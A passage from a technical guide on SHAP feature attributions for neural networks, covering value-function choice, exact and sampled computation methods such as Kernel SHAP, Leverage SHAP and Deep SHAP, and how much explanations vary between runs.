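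One proposed remedy drops symmetry and counts only the feature orderings that add causes before their effects, so a feature that merely copies an earlier one gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues reply that the results then depend heavily on how much the analyst already knows about the causes.

Two of their objections apply even when the features are independent. When a model multiplies features that average zero, as the toy network did, the features get equal shares of the output however much they differ in size. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. The equal split comes from averaging over all coalitions, and another value function of the same general kind would not change it. They also object to comparing the output with its average. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and the average output may never occur. The two-input network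 outputs only 0 or 1, yet marginal and conditional SHAP both explain why it gave 1 instead of 0.5. Using a single reference avoids this problem, provided the analyst can say which alternative the explanation is about.

### Matching the value function to the question

None of these arguments identifies a value function that is best for every purpose, but each is strong for a particular question.

An analyst who wants to know which inputs a network responds to should use marginal SHAP. Most comparisons between a teacher and its student have this aim. The background should consist of whole rows from the population on which the networks will be used, and the analyst must use the same background and explainer settings for both networks.

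A single reference fits better when the question is why the network gave this output rather than another specific one. The reference should represent that other case and match the input on anything the explanation should leave out.

Conditional SHAP is the right choice for showing what a feature reveals about the output, directly or through other features. An auditor looking for hidden dependence on sex would need it, and would have to report how the conditional distribution was estimated and which features were included in the analysis.

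If the network predicts very accurately, conditional SHAP comes closest to showing a researcher what matters in the world. But the gene experiment suggests that choosing a suitable model can help as much as choosing the value function.

Strong correlation between features makes marginal SHAP harder to defend, because it evaluates the network on more unrealistic inputs. Chen and colleagues suggest re-expressing the inputs as independent factors where possible, so that marginal and conditional SHAP agree. Otherwise, marginal SHAP still describes how the network behaves, but partly on inputs it will never receive in use.

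## Computing SHAP values for a neural network

Once an analyst has chosen the value function and the background data, each SHAP value is fully determined, but computing it directly from the definition requires many runs of the network. Ten features form 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 coalitions. Marginal SHAP averages the network's output over the background data for each coalition, so with 100 background rows, explaining one input takes 1,024 × 100 = 102,400 runs. Each additional feature doubles the count. With 20 features, explaining one input takes about 105 million runs, or 29 hours at one millisecond per run.

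Graphics cards speed up the exact calculation because they run a small network on many inputs at once. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) enumerated up to 2<sup>20</sup> coalitions in seconds this way, but the program ran out of memory with more than 20 features. Most software therefore estimates SHAP values from a sample of coalitions, or uses the network's internals to calculate a quantity that takes less computation.

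A network with a single unit is small enough to check these methods by hand. It computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; 2x_1 + x_2 - 2)$$

which is a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, the common activation function that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Take the input (1, 1) and the single reference (0, 0). With no features present the weighted sum is −2, with only $x_1$ it is 0, with only $x_2$ it is −1, and with both it is 1. The network therefore outputs 0 for every coalition except the full one, where it outputs 1. Whichever feature arrives second adds the whole 1, so the exact SHAP values are 1/2 and 1/2. The first input has twice the weight of the second, but neither can get the unit above zero alone.

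### When exact values are within reach

Complexity results suggest that no fast method for computing SHAP values will work for every network. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that, when features are independent, computing SHAP is as hard as computing the model's average output. This is easy for linear regression and decision trees, but #P-hard for networks with sigmoid activations. #P-hard means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle, whereas the better-known NP problems only involve deciding whether a solution exists. Using a single reference avoids averaging over background rows, but the problem can still be hard. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) extends the hardness results to single-reference and marginal SHAP for several kinds of network, including ReLU networks.

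Restricting a network's shape can make its SHAP values easier to compute. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) studies binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. Computing SHAP values for them becomes tractable if both width and sparsity stay fixed, but limiting depth alone doesn't help. Few networks in use are binarized and restricted in this way.

These are worst-case results, so a particular network may still be manageable. Boetius and colleagues exploit this with tools developed to prove safety properties of networks. Their algorithm handles coalitions in groups, such as all those in which feature 3 is present and feature 7 is absent. It pushes intervals through the network layer by layer to get guaranteed lower and upper limits on the output for the whole group. Weighting these limits by the group's share in Shapley's formula and adding them up gives a lower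 and upper bound on each SHAP value. If the bounds are too far apart, the algorithm splits a group on one more feature and repeats.

In the one-unit network, $x_1$ adds between 0 and 1 depending on the coalition, so its SHAP value must lie between 0 and 1. Splitting the coalitions by whether they include $x_2$ gives the exact value. $x_1$ adds exactly 0 when $x_2$ is absent and exactly 1 when it is present, and each case has weight 1/2, so the SHAP value of $x_1$ is 1/2.

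On tabular data with 100 background rows, Boetius and colleagues computed exact values for up to 2<sup>25</sup> coalitions in a little over five minutes. For a dataset with 60 features, they reached bounds within 10% of the output being divided among the features, but not within 1%. The number of features doesn't reliably predict difficulty, because the method failed to produce tight bounds on three datasets with fewer than 60. Replacing ReLU with the smoother tanh activation function also increased the time on one dataset from 25 to 670 seconds.

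Their most striking case is an image network for handwritten digits. They divided the picture into an 8 × 8 grid, which makes 2<sup>64</sup> coalitions, and computed the exact values in 34 seconds. This was possible because the output was constant over very many coalitions. The all-zero reference probably partly explains this, since a black square at the edge of a digit looks the same whether it is present or absent. Photographs have few such squares, so the result is unlikely to carry over to them.

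### Sampling orders of arrival

The simplest estimation method, permutation sampling, follows the definition of a SHAP value as an average over feature orders. It draws a random order of the features and starts from an input whose values all come from a background row. It then switches the features to their actual values one at a time, in that order, and records how much the output changes at each step. A feature's estimated SHAP value is the average change in output when that feature is switched, taken over many orders and background rows.

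Evaluating one order of the $n$ features with one background row takes $n + 1$ runs of the network and gives one contribution for every feature, because each contribution is the difference between the outputs of two consecutive runs. The random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many orders.

In the one-unit network, the order $x_1, x_2$ gives contributions of (0, 1) and the reverse order gives (1, 0). A program that stopped after one order would be badly wrong about both features, even though the contributions in any order add up to the output of 1.

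### Kernel SHAP

Permutation sampling uses each coalition for at most two features. Kernel SHAP uses every coalition for all of them, by treating the calculation as a regression. Lundberg and Lee proved that the SHAP values are the coefficients of the best additive approximation to the value function, provided each coalition has the right weight. Charnes and colleagues had published an equivalent result for game theory in 1988. The quantity to minimise is

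$$\sum_{0<|S|<n} \pi(S)\Bigl(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$$

and the weight, the Shapley kernel, is

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weight is infinite and they appear as conditions that the solution must meet exactly. Among the rest, very small and very large coalitions have the highest weights. With 10 features, a coalition of one feature has weight 0.1 and a coalition of five has weight about 0.0014, a seventieth as much.

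A run of Kernel SHAP has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of coalitions, with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel.
2. For each coalition, fill in the absent features from each background row and average the network's outputs.
3. Weight each coalition by its Shapley kernel divided by the probability of drawing it. With the probabilities in step 1 the two cancel, so every draw counts equally.
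4. Solve the regression under the condition that the coefficients add up to the output minus the background average.

With 20 features and 100 background rows, a sample of 2,000 coalitions takes 200,000 runs instead of 105 million. The one-unit network needs no sampling because its only intermediate coalitions are $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$. Both have value 0 and the same weight, so the regression minimises $\phi_1^2 + \phi_2^2$ subject to $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 1$, which gives $\phi_1 = \phi_2 = 1/2$.

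Lundberg and Lee compared Kernel SHAP with an older sampling method on two decision trees, one with 10 features and one that used 3 of its 100 features. Kernel SHAP was more accurate for the same number of evaluations, especially when they added regularisation to the regression. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) observe in *Shapley Values* that if the value function is additive, the estimate is exact once the sample contains enough different coalitions to determine the coefficients. The remaining sampling error therefore comes entirely from interactions, and a network with strong interactions needs a larger sample.

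### Why programs sample coalitions in pairs

Good implementations of Kernel SHAP evaluate each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, found that this pairing cut the squared error of their own estimator by a factor of about four or more at every sample size. Practitioners used the technique for years before anyone could fully explain why it worked.

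Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, trace the benefit to a symmetry in Shapley's formula. Imagine a value function that gives every coalition the same value as its complement. If adding feature $i$ to a coalition $S$ raises the value by 3, then adding $i$ to the coalition of everything outside $S$ lowers it by 3. The formula weights both changes equally, so they cancel and every SHAP value is zero. Any value function is the sum of a part of this kind and a part that changes sign between a coalition and its complement,

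$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(v(S) - v(N \setminus S)\bigr)$$

and only this odd part affects the SHAP values. Evaluating coalitions in pairs isolates it. Without pairing, the even part acts as noise in the regression.

Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) prove in *PolySHAP* that paired Kernel SHAP returns the same estimates as a larger regression with an extra term for every pair of features, without fitting those terms. The paired method is therefore exact, given enough coalitions, for any network whose features interact only in pairs.

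### Choosing coalitions better

Musco and Witter also change the probabilities in step 1. Their Leverage SHAP picks a coalition size at random, with every size equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. With 10 features, 39% of draws under the Shapley kernel are coalitions of one or nine features, compared with 22% under Leverage SHAP. The new probabilities are proportional to leverage scores, a standard statistical measure of how much one row of data can affect a regression.

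The change makes a guarantee possible. With a number of coalitions on the order of $n\log(n/\delta) + n/(\epsilon\delta)$, the estimate $\hat\phi$ satisfies

$$\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The budget grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The catch is $\gamma$, which compares what the best additive approximation leaves unexplained with what it explains. Strong interactions make $\gamma$ large, and nobody can compute it without the exact SHAP values. The guarantee is therefore a good reason to prefer the method, but it doesn't give a user an error bar for a particular explanation.

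In tests on eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had on average about half the squared error of the optimised Kernel SHAP in the standard SHAP library, which means roughly 30% less error before squaring. On a dataset of crime statistics, with ten coalitions per feature, the median squared error relative to the size of the attribution was 0.088 for plain Kernel SHAP, 0.016 for the optimised version and 0.009 for Leverage SHAP. Most of the improvement over plain Kernel SHAP came from pairing coalitions and not drawing the same one twice, which both the optimised version and Leverage SHAP do. Musco and Witter ran these tests on tree models because exact SHAP values are easy to compute for trees. Boetius and colleagues later repeated the comparison on neural networks, using their own exact values, and Leverage SHAP again did better than Kernel SHAP.

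Newer estimators replace the additive regression with a richer model of the value function. RegressionMSR fits boosted decision trees to the sampled coalitions, takes the exact SHAP values of the trees and then corrects for what the trees got wrong. OddSHAP, which Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues introduced with their explanation of pairing, uses trees only to find the important interactions and fits those of odd order in a regression. Their benchmark includes two neural networks small enough for exact values. At about 100 coalitions per feature, the average squared errors, in units of 10<sup>−5</sup>, were:

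| Estimator | Text classifier, 14 features | Vision transformer, 16 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 62 | 12 |
| Leverage SHAP | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| RegressionMSR | 3.1 | 1.0 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank across the benchmark's eight cases, but RegressionMSR beat it on both networks. RegressionMSR is still not an obvious choice for networks, since Boetius and colleagues found that TreeMSR, a tree-based estimator from the same family, did well on some networks and poorly on others. Leverage SHAP is a more cautious default because it is simple, comes with a guarantee, and has outperformed Kernel SHAP on both trees and networks.

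All these methods fix how coalitions are drawn before any outputs are computed. In *ShapleyOG*, Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) instead use earlier results to choose each new pair of coalitions. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction, and evaluate the pair that should most reduce the uncertainty about the SHAP values. The fitting adds computing time, but according to Rundel and colleagues, the method beats the fixed schemes at equal total computing time when each coalition takes at least about a tenth of a second to evaluate and a few thousand coalitions are enough. A network that takes a millisecond per input needs a tenth of a second per coalition with 100 background rows, if it processes them one by one.

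### Choosing the background rows

The 100 background rows introduce sampling error if they stand in for a population of 20,000 customers. Another 100 customers would give different SHAP values, even if the program enumerated every coalition. If the analyst instead defines the explanation relative to those 100 rows, averaging over them is exact.

Random selection reduces this error slowly. An average over 100 random points typically has a relative error of around 10%, and getting to 1% takes 10,000 points. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) instead select rows by kernel thinning, an algorithm that looks for a small subset whose distribution is close to that of the full data. They prove that the resulting error in the value function is at most the distance between the two distributions times the largest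 output the network can give. This is a worst-case bound, so it gives little indication of how large the error will be in practice.

On neural networks for five tabular datasets, compressing the background data lowered the error of SHAP and a related measure of overall feature importance by 20% to 45% compared with choosing rows at random. Over a larger set of tasks, random selection often needed two to three times as many rows to do as well. Compressing 20,000 rows to 128 took less than a second, while explaining about 9,000 inputs with Kernel SHAP and 128 background rows took 30 minutes. Cluster centres, which people often use to summarise a background, did not reliably represent the data better than random rows and often led to larger errors in the explanations.

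Baniecki and colleagues treated the explanation computed with the full validation data as the correct answer. Their experiments show how closely explanations computed with a small background match those computed with a large one. The gain is in addition to any from choosing coalitions better.

### Deep SHAP and the one-unit network

The methods so far, apart from Verified SHAP, need only the network's outputs. An analyst who has the weights can use Deep SHAP, a much faster method also from Lundberg and Lee. It calculates SHAP values for the simple components of a network, such as a weighted sum or an activation function, and combines them from the output back to the input. It adapts DeepLIFT, an earlier explainer that also works backwards through the layers.

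For each component of the network, Deep SHAP computes a multiplier, which is the component's SHAP value for an input divided by the difference between that input and its reference value. It then multiplies the multipliers along each path through the network and adds the products, as the chain rule does for derivatives. A feature's attribution is its total multiplier times its difference from its reference value. One forward pass and one backward pass compute the attributions for all the features, however many there are.

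In the one-unit network, the weighted sum rises from −2 at the reference to 1 at the input, a change of 3. The output of the ReLU rises from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT's rescale rule, which does the same as Deep SHAP for a component with one input, gives the ReLU a multiplier of 1/3. The weighted sum passes on 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, so the attributions are

$$\phi_1 = 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 1 = \tfrac{2}{3} \qquad\qquad \phi_2 = 1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 1 = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

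The exact values are 1/2 and 1/2, but Deep SHAP assigns the first feature twice as much as the second. Each component is correct on its own, because the SHAP values of the weighted sum are exactly 2 and 1 and the ReLU has only one input, which gets all the credit. The error comes from combining them. The multiplier of 1/3 replaces the ReLU with a straight line between the reference and the input, where each feature would contribute in proportion to its weight. The actual ReLU outputs zero unless both features are present.

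Both attributions sum to 1. Users often check that SHAP values add up to the difference between the output and the background average. This check can reveal a fault, but passing it is only weak evidence that the values are correct, because Deep SHAP meets the condition by construction, Kernel SHAP imposes it on the regression, and permutation sampling meets it even after a single feature order that gives (0, 1).

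Lundberg and Lee state that Deep SHAP assumes independent features and a linear network. The method is exact if every ReLU stays on the same side of zero for all coalitions. For example, with +2 in place of −2, the one-unit network would never reach its flat part, and Deep SHAP would correctly give 2 and 1. Deep networks contain many units that switch sides between coalitions, and there is no general rule for how far the resulting errors cancel. Using more background rows does not remove these errors, because they occur separately for each reference.

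### Gradient-based SHAP

The other fast route uses gradients, which measure how the output responds to a very small change in each input. The version in the SHAP library is known as expected gradients. It draws a background row $X$ and a random point on the straight line from $X$ to the input $x$, takes the gradient there, and multiplies it by the distance between $x$ and $X$:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{X,\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - X_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(X + \alpha(x - X)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

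where $\alpha$ is uniform between 0 and 1. With a single reference this is Integrated Gradients, an explainer in its own right.

At the point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the weighted sum of the one-unit network is $3\alpha - 2$. It is negative for the first two thirds of the line, where the gradient is zero. On the last third the gradient is (2, 1), so the attributions are again 2/3 and 1/3. Deep SHAP and expected gradients therefore agree exactly, which an analyst might take as confirmation, although both differ from the exact SHAP values.

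Expected gradients moves all the features from the reference to the input together, while SHAP switches them one at a time. The two methods agree for some functions, such as the toy network that multiplies its two inputs, where both attribute one half to each input. They differ for a ReLU that activates only when several features are present together, and in that case more samples bring the expected gradients estimate closer to a number that is not the SHAP value. The error from using too few samples, however, is visible in the sum of the attributions, which in the example is either 0 or 3 with a single random point.

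The method needs a network with usable gradients, and the computation it requires depends on the number of sampled points rather than the number of features. Compressing the background also helps here. Baniecki and colleagues used it to reduce the error relative to the full background by 35% on handwritten digits and 21% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

### Pixels, patches and tokens

In tabular data, the features are usually the columns. For images and text, the analyst has to choose the features, and this choice determines how much computation is needed. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 features if each pixel counts as a feature. If the image is divided into a 4 × 4 grid of patches, it has 16 features, which form 65,536 coalitions, few enough to enumerate. Analysts also use superpixels, which are connected regions of similar colour. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco used 14 superpixels for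 one image network, 9 or 16 patches for vision transformers, and film-review excerpts of length 14 for a text classifier. Lundberg and Lee used individual pixels as features for small digit images, and took 50,000 samples to explain one image with Kernel SHAP.

Grouping features changes the SHAP values as well as the amount of computation needed. Suppose a text network receives "not unhappy" as the three tokens "not", "un" and "happy", and outputs 1 if all three are present and 0 otherwise. With tokens as features, each gets 1/3, so the word "unhappy" gets 2/3 in total. With words as features, "not" and "unhappy" get 1/2 each, so the value for "not" rises from 1/3 to 1/2 although the text and the network are the same.

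This happens because Shapley's rule divides a joint effect equally among the features involved, so merging two of them leaves fewer to share it. Merging does not change the totals for an effect that involves at most two features. If both are in the same group, the group gets the whole effect, as its members together did before, and if they are in different groups, each group gets half. Summing pixel-level SHAP values over a region therefore gives the region's own SHAP value when the network has no interactions beyond pairs, but not in general. Image networks are unlikely to meet that condition because they respond to whole shapes.

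Coarse groups can also hide evidence. If one half of a patch raises the score by 2 and the other half lowers it by 2, the patch may get a value of zero, and a reader would think it has no effect on the score. But a single pixel rarely changes a network's output much, so pixel-level estimates spread a small signal over thousands of features and need very large samples. Exact values for 16 patches are less detailed than estimates for 50,176 pixels, but they have no sampling error.

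Attributions are comparable across networks only if the features are the same. If two language models split a sentence into different tokens, whole words are the natural features for both. For images, the analyst should fix the regions once and reuse them for every network.

### Language models and other long inputs

A prompt of a thousand words has too many coalitions to enumerate, and each coalition needs a full run of a large model. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies single-reference SHAP to language models that process financial text, lists the amount of computation required as a notable limitation.

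One approach uses sparsity, meaning that a transformer's output often depends on relatively few combinations of its inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note in *ProxySPEX* that an earlier framework for measuring interactions handles up to around 20 features, while SPEX, its predecessor, handles about 1,000. ProxySPEX fits boosted trees to the model's outputs on a sample of coalitions and extracts the important interactions from the trees. According to Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, it estimates SHAP values better than Kernel SHAP with fewer than about five coalitions per feature, and about equally well with more.

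The method is attractive for language models because such a small budget is realistic for them. But it produces the SHAP values of the trees. If the trees cannot represent the language model's behaviour, adding more coalitions will not correct the estimate. In the benchmark of Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, an uncorrected proxy had nearly five times the squared error of Leverage SHAP on the text classifier. That test used about 100 coalitions per feature, a budget at which a proxy helps least.

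*TokenShapley* (2025) traces a language model's answers to tokens in its context. It draws on nearest-neighbour models, for which exact Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time. The players in that result are stored data points rather than input features, so the result does not make SHAP tractable for the language model itself.

### Methods compared

In the table, $n$ is the number of features, $B$ the number of background rows and $m$ the number of sampled coalitions. The compute figures are for explaining one input.

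| Method | Access to the network | Cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enumeration | Outputs | $2^n \times B$ runs | None for the stated background |
| Verified SHAP | Weights and architecture | Varies widely, exponential at worst | None if it finishes, otherwise known bounds |
| Permutation sampling | Outputs | $n + 1$ runs per order and background row | Too few orders |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs | $m \times B$ runs and a regression | Too few coalitions, worse with strong interactions |
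| Leverage SHAP | Outputs | As for Kernel SHAP | As for Kernel SHAP, usually smaller |
| RegressionMSR, OddSHAP | Outputs | $m \times B$ runs, fitting of trees | Too few coalitions, uneven results across networks |
| ShapleyOG | Outputs | $m \times B$ runs, repeated model fitting | Too few coalitions |
| ProxySPEX | Outputs | $m \times B$ runs, fitting of trees | Trees that do not match the network |
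| Deep SHAP | Weights and architecture | One forward and one backward pass per background row | Straight lines in place of nonlinear units |
| Expected gradients | Gradients | One gradient per sampled point | A different quantity from SHAP, and too few points |

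## Measuring how much SHAP varies between runs

Two runs of Kernel SHAP on the same network and input usually give different numbers, because the program randomly samples background rows and, when there are too many to enumerate, coalitions. In an example from *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023), three runs with identical settings on a dataset of dry beans did not select the same four features. Before comparing the explanations of two networks, an analyst therefore needs to know how much two explanations of one network tend to differ. Repeated runs of the explainer are enough to measure this noise floor.

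### Changing one seed at a time

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, compare two sources of randomness by giving each its own seed, the number that starts a program's random draws. They measure rerun variation by keeping the trained model fixed and changing the seed that selects the background rows. They measure the effect of retraining by training the model with a new seed and keeping the explainer's settings fixed. Only rerun variation belongs in the noise floor, because retraining produces a different network that may actually use the features differently.

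They tested five types of model: decision trees, random forests, boosted trees, a plain neural network and FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data. Each explanation used 100 background rows, as is common in SHAP's own tutorials. They ran SHAP five times on each input, which gives ten pairs of runs. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting whether borrowers will fall seriously behind on payments, one run over 9,000 test applicants took about 24 hours on a graphics card.

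Whether retraining or new background rows changed the explanations more depended on the model and the dataset. Retraining generally had the larger effect on German Credit (988 rows) and Diabetes (392 rows), perhaps because a small training set allows more varied models. New background rows had the larger effect on Give Me Some Credit and the census dataset ACS Income, which have about 45,000 rows each. With a large dataset, an analyst can't assume that a difference between two explanations comes mainly from differences between the networks.

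### Why distance and rank can disagree

Suppose two runs on one input give the attributions (0.101, 0.099, 0.020) and (0.098, 0.102, 0.020). Their Euclidean distance is

$$\sqrt{0.003^2 + 0.003^2 + 0^2} \approx 0.004$$

which is tiny, but the most important feature has changed. The reverse can happen too. The attributions (0.30, 0.10, 0.02) and (0.22, 0.17, 0.03) are about 0.107 apart, 25 times as far, and rank the features identically.

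Hwang and colleagues therefore add two measures that rank features by the absolute size of their SHAP values. The top-3 Jaccard distance is the fraction of distinct features across two top-three lists that appear in only one of them. It equals 0 for identical sets, 0.5 if one feature differs, 0.8 if two differ and 1 if all three do. It ignores order within the top three, so it is 0 in the first example.

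Rank-biased overlap does take order into account. If $A_\ell$ is the proportion of features that two top-$\ell$ lists share, and $d$ is the number of features, then

$$S = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d} p^{\ell-1}A_\ell + p^d A_d, \qquad p = 1 - \tfrac{1}{d}$$

and the distance is $1 - S$. Agreement near the top counts more because it enters every later list as well. In the first example the top-one lists share nothing and the longer lists agree fully, so $S$ is 2/3 and the distance is 1/3.

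### Random references and what they can tell

A distance of 0.004 or 1/3 means little without a scale. Hwang and colleagues provide one by calculating how far apart randomly generated explanations would be. For Euclidean distance, they divide a total of $T = 0.4$ among the features at random, using a Dirichlet distribution in which a leading group of $r$ features receives a proportion $\rho$ on average. The typical distance between two such explanations is

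$$T\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\kappa+1}\Bigl(1-\sum_{i=1}^{d} m_i^2\Bigr)}$$

where $m_i$ is the average proportion that feature $i$ receives. This is $\rho/r$ for a feature in the leading group and $(1-\rho)/(d-r)$ for any other. A larger $\kappa$ means less random variation. They try a range of values for $\rho$ and $\kappa$ and take the lowest result as the threshold. For the ten features of Give Me Some Credit, with $r = 3$, that works out at about 0.125.

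For ranks, they use a Mallows model, which generates altered copies of one ordering. Each pair of features whose order is reversed multiplies a copy's probability by $q$, so with $q = 0.4$ a copy with two neighbours swapped is 0.4 times as likely as an unchanged copy. The threshold is again the lowest average distance over several values of $q$.

With 100 randomly drawn background rows, almost no Euclidean distances exceeded their threshold, while up to 49% of top-3 distances exceeded theirs, depending on the dataset and model. On Give Me Some Credit, the top-3 figure ranged from 10% to 65% across the models and three ways of choosing the rows. The thresholds explain part of this contrast. The top-3 threshold is below 0.5, the smallest distance above zero, so one changed feature is enough to exceed it. The Euclidean threshold is much more lenient, especially on Give Me Some Credit, where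 only 6.7% of borrowers fall seriously behind and most predictions are probably within a few percentage points of the average. Hwang and colleagues describe the references as pragmatic yardsticks that depend on their assumptions. They also chose the central settings to roughly match their observed results, so the references are less independent of the data they are used to assess.

Neither reference shows how much distance noise alone produces. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations computed from 100 random rows differed from the explanation computed from all the training rows by an average of 0.006 to 0.010, depending on the model. A gap of 0.05 between two networks would be well below the random reference of 0.125 but several times larger than this sampling error. The analyst should compare such a gap with the distances between actual reruns.

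### How often the leading feature changed

Counting how often two runs produce different top features requires no threshold. The table gives the results for FT-Transformer with 100 background rows, as percentages of all pairs of runs. "Compressed" rows are those chosen by kernel thinning, as Baniecki and colleagues proposed.

| Dataset | Top-three set differs, random rows | Leading feature differs, random rows | Leading feature differs, compressed rows |
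|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 28% | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Diabetes | 30% | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 49% | 42.9% | 32.0% |

On Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature differed between the five random-background runs for 67.7% of applicants. Compression made these differences less common, but by less than its effect on the size of the errors might suggest. In Baniecki and colleagues' test on the same dataset, with a different network, compression cut Kernel SHAP's average error by 39% and halved the spread of that error. On the two small datasets, it did not reduce changes in the leading feature.

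Hwang and colleagues suggest that many features on Give Me Some Credit have similar, small SHAP values, so slight changes reorder them. Their averages are consistent with this, but they did not measure the gaps between neighbouring features in individual explanations. If they are right, the 42.9% shows that the label "most important feature" is unreliable on this dataset, but not that the SHAP values themselves are far off.

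SHAP values can vary widely between runs even when the model's prediction is confident. FT-Transformer gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, yet no two of the five runs had the same top three features. The SHAP value for credit amount ranged from 0.018 to 0.088, and its rank ranged from first to sixth. This applicant is an extreme case. The median applicant in the dataset had three features that ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs, while this applicant had none.

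Hwang and colleagues warn that they could not fully control the sampling of coalitions. When Kernel SHAP sampled coalitions, the coalition seed had no effect, so changing only the background seed did not isolate the effect of the background. This matters for German Credit, where the program evaluated at most 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions of 16 features. It should matter little for Give Me Some Credit, where 1,024 evaluations cover every coalition of the ten features, so the frequent changes there almost certainly come from the background rows.

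Coalition sampling is a larger concern in their test on a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, where 1,024 coalitions is fewer than four per feature. The leading feature differed in 34% to 38% of pairs of explanations. Each explanation also gave non-zero values to only ten features, so these differences reflect instability in both which features were selected and the values they received.

### Stable answers that are further off

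Using K-means cluster centres of the training data as the background almost removes variation between runs, because the centres change little from one run to the next. But on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations with K-means backgrounds were on average 0.026 to 0.051 away from the full-background explanation, about three to eight times as far as those with random rows. For the decision tree, the set of top three features differed from the full-background set in 89% of comparisons with K-means, 16% with compressed rows and 6% with random rows.

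The decision tree gives the cleanest comparison between the sampled and full-background runs. For some neural networks, the two runs implied different outputs for the same input, with a difference as large as 0.216 for FT-Transformer. Hwang and colleagues therefore do not attribute the distances between those runs to the background alone.

Suppose a model outputs 1 for anyone with more than five late payments and 0 for everyone else. Nine people in the background have no late payments and one has ten, so the average output is 0.1. For an applicant with ten late payments, the SHAP value of late payments is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the background is summarised as a single cluster, the centre is one late payment, which the program rounds to the nearest value in the data, 0. The model outputs 0 there, so the SHAP value is 1 in every run. A single background row drawn at random gives a SHAP value of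 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, so the value varies between runs but averages to the correct 0.9.

The clustered background has changed the value function, so the answer of 1 is exact for that background but wrong for an analyst who wants to explain the prediction against the whole population. Reruns cannot reveal this kind of error, because a noise floor of zero shows only that the explainer gives the same result each time. Reruns also cannot reveal the errors of Deep SHAP, which gives the same wrong attributions for the one-unit network every time if the reference is fixed.

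### Enlarging the background

Using more background rows reduces the variation between runs without changing the values being estimated, as long as the program draws the rows at random from the same population. For FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows lowered the proportion of run pairs with different sets of top-three features from 49% to 19%. The improvement was not steady across background sizes for every model and dataset.

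On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows reduced disagreement to almost zero. On German Credit, even with all 790 rows, the top-three sets for the two neural networks still differed in about 9% to 13% of pairs, except with K-means. The choice of rows could no longer vary between runs, so coalition sampling is the likely cause. The analyst then needs to sample more coalitions, because the background can't grow any further.

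Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, isolated the effect of the background data by using Deep SHAP, which does not sample coalitions. They applied it to a small neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care, with 100 reruns for each background size. Increasing the background from 100 to 1,000 rows cut the variance of the SHAP values by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the feature. For independent draws, theory predicts that the variance falls by a factor of about ten, which reduces the typical error by a factor of about three.

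Yuan and colleagues also ranked the features by their total importance over all patients. The most and least important features changed rank less between runs than those in the middle. Even with 1,000 background rows, the exact order was not fully repeatable, so a large background dataset does not justify reporting a complete ranking.

### Error from sampling coalitions

In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) ran Kernel SHAP 250 times on one census prediction and found that almost all of its error was variance rather than bias. Comparing reruns therefore reveals nearly all the error that comes from sampling coalitions. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions, so an analyst can measure it in several short runs and scale it down to estimate the variance of a longer one. A run with 2,000 coalitions, for example, should have about a tenth of the variance of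 runs with 200.

Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation of any SHAP value falls below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest values. This limits the size of the errors, but features with similar values can still be ranked in the wrong order. If the exact values are 0.101, 0.099 and 0.020, the 1% threshold allows a standard deviation of about 0.0008. With independent, normally distributed errors, about 4% of runs would then reverse the first two features. The calculation also treats the background as fixed, so it leaves out the variation from drawing new background rows.

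### A procedure for setting the noise floor

1. **Fix the settings.** Choose the value function, the population for the background, the number of rows and the number of coalitions. Run the explainer twice with the same seed. If the results differ, the seed does not control all the random draws.

2. **Run the explainer five times on each of about 50 inputs**, with new background rows and coalitions each time. Five runs are enough for a first estimate over many inputs but say little about a single one: a feature that leads in 80% of runs has a 33% chance of leading in all five. With 20 runs that chance is about 1%, so 20 is a better number when a decision depends on one explanation.

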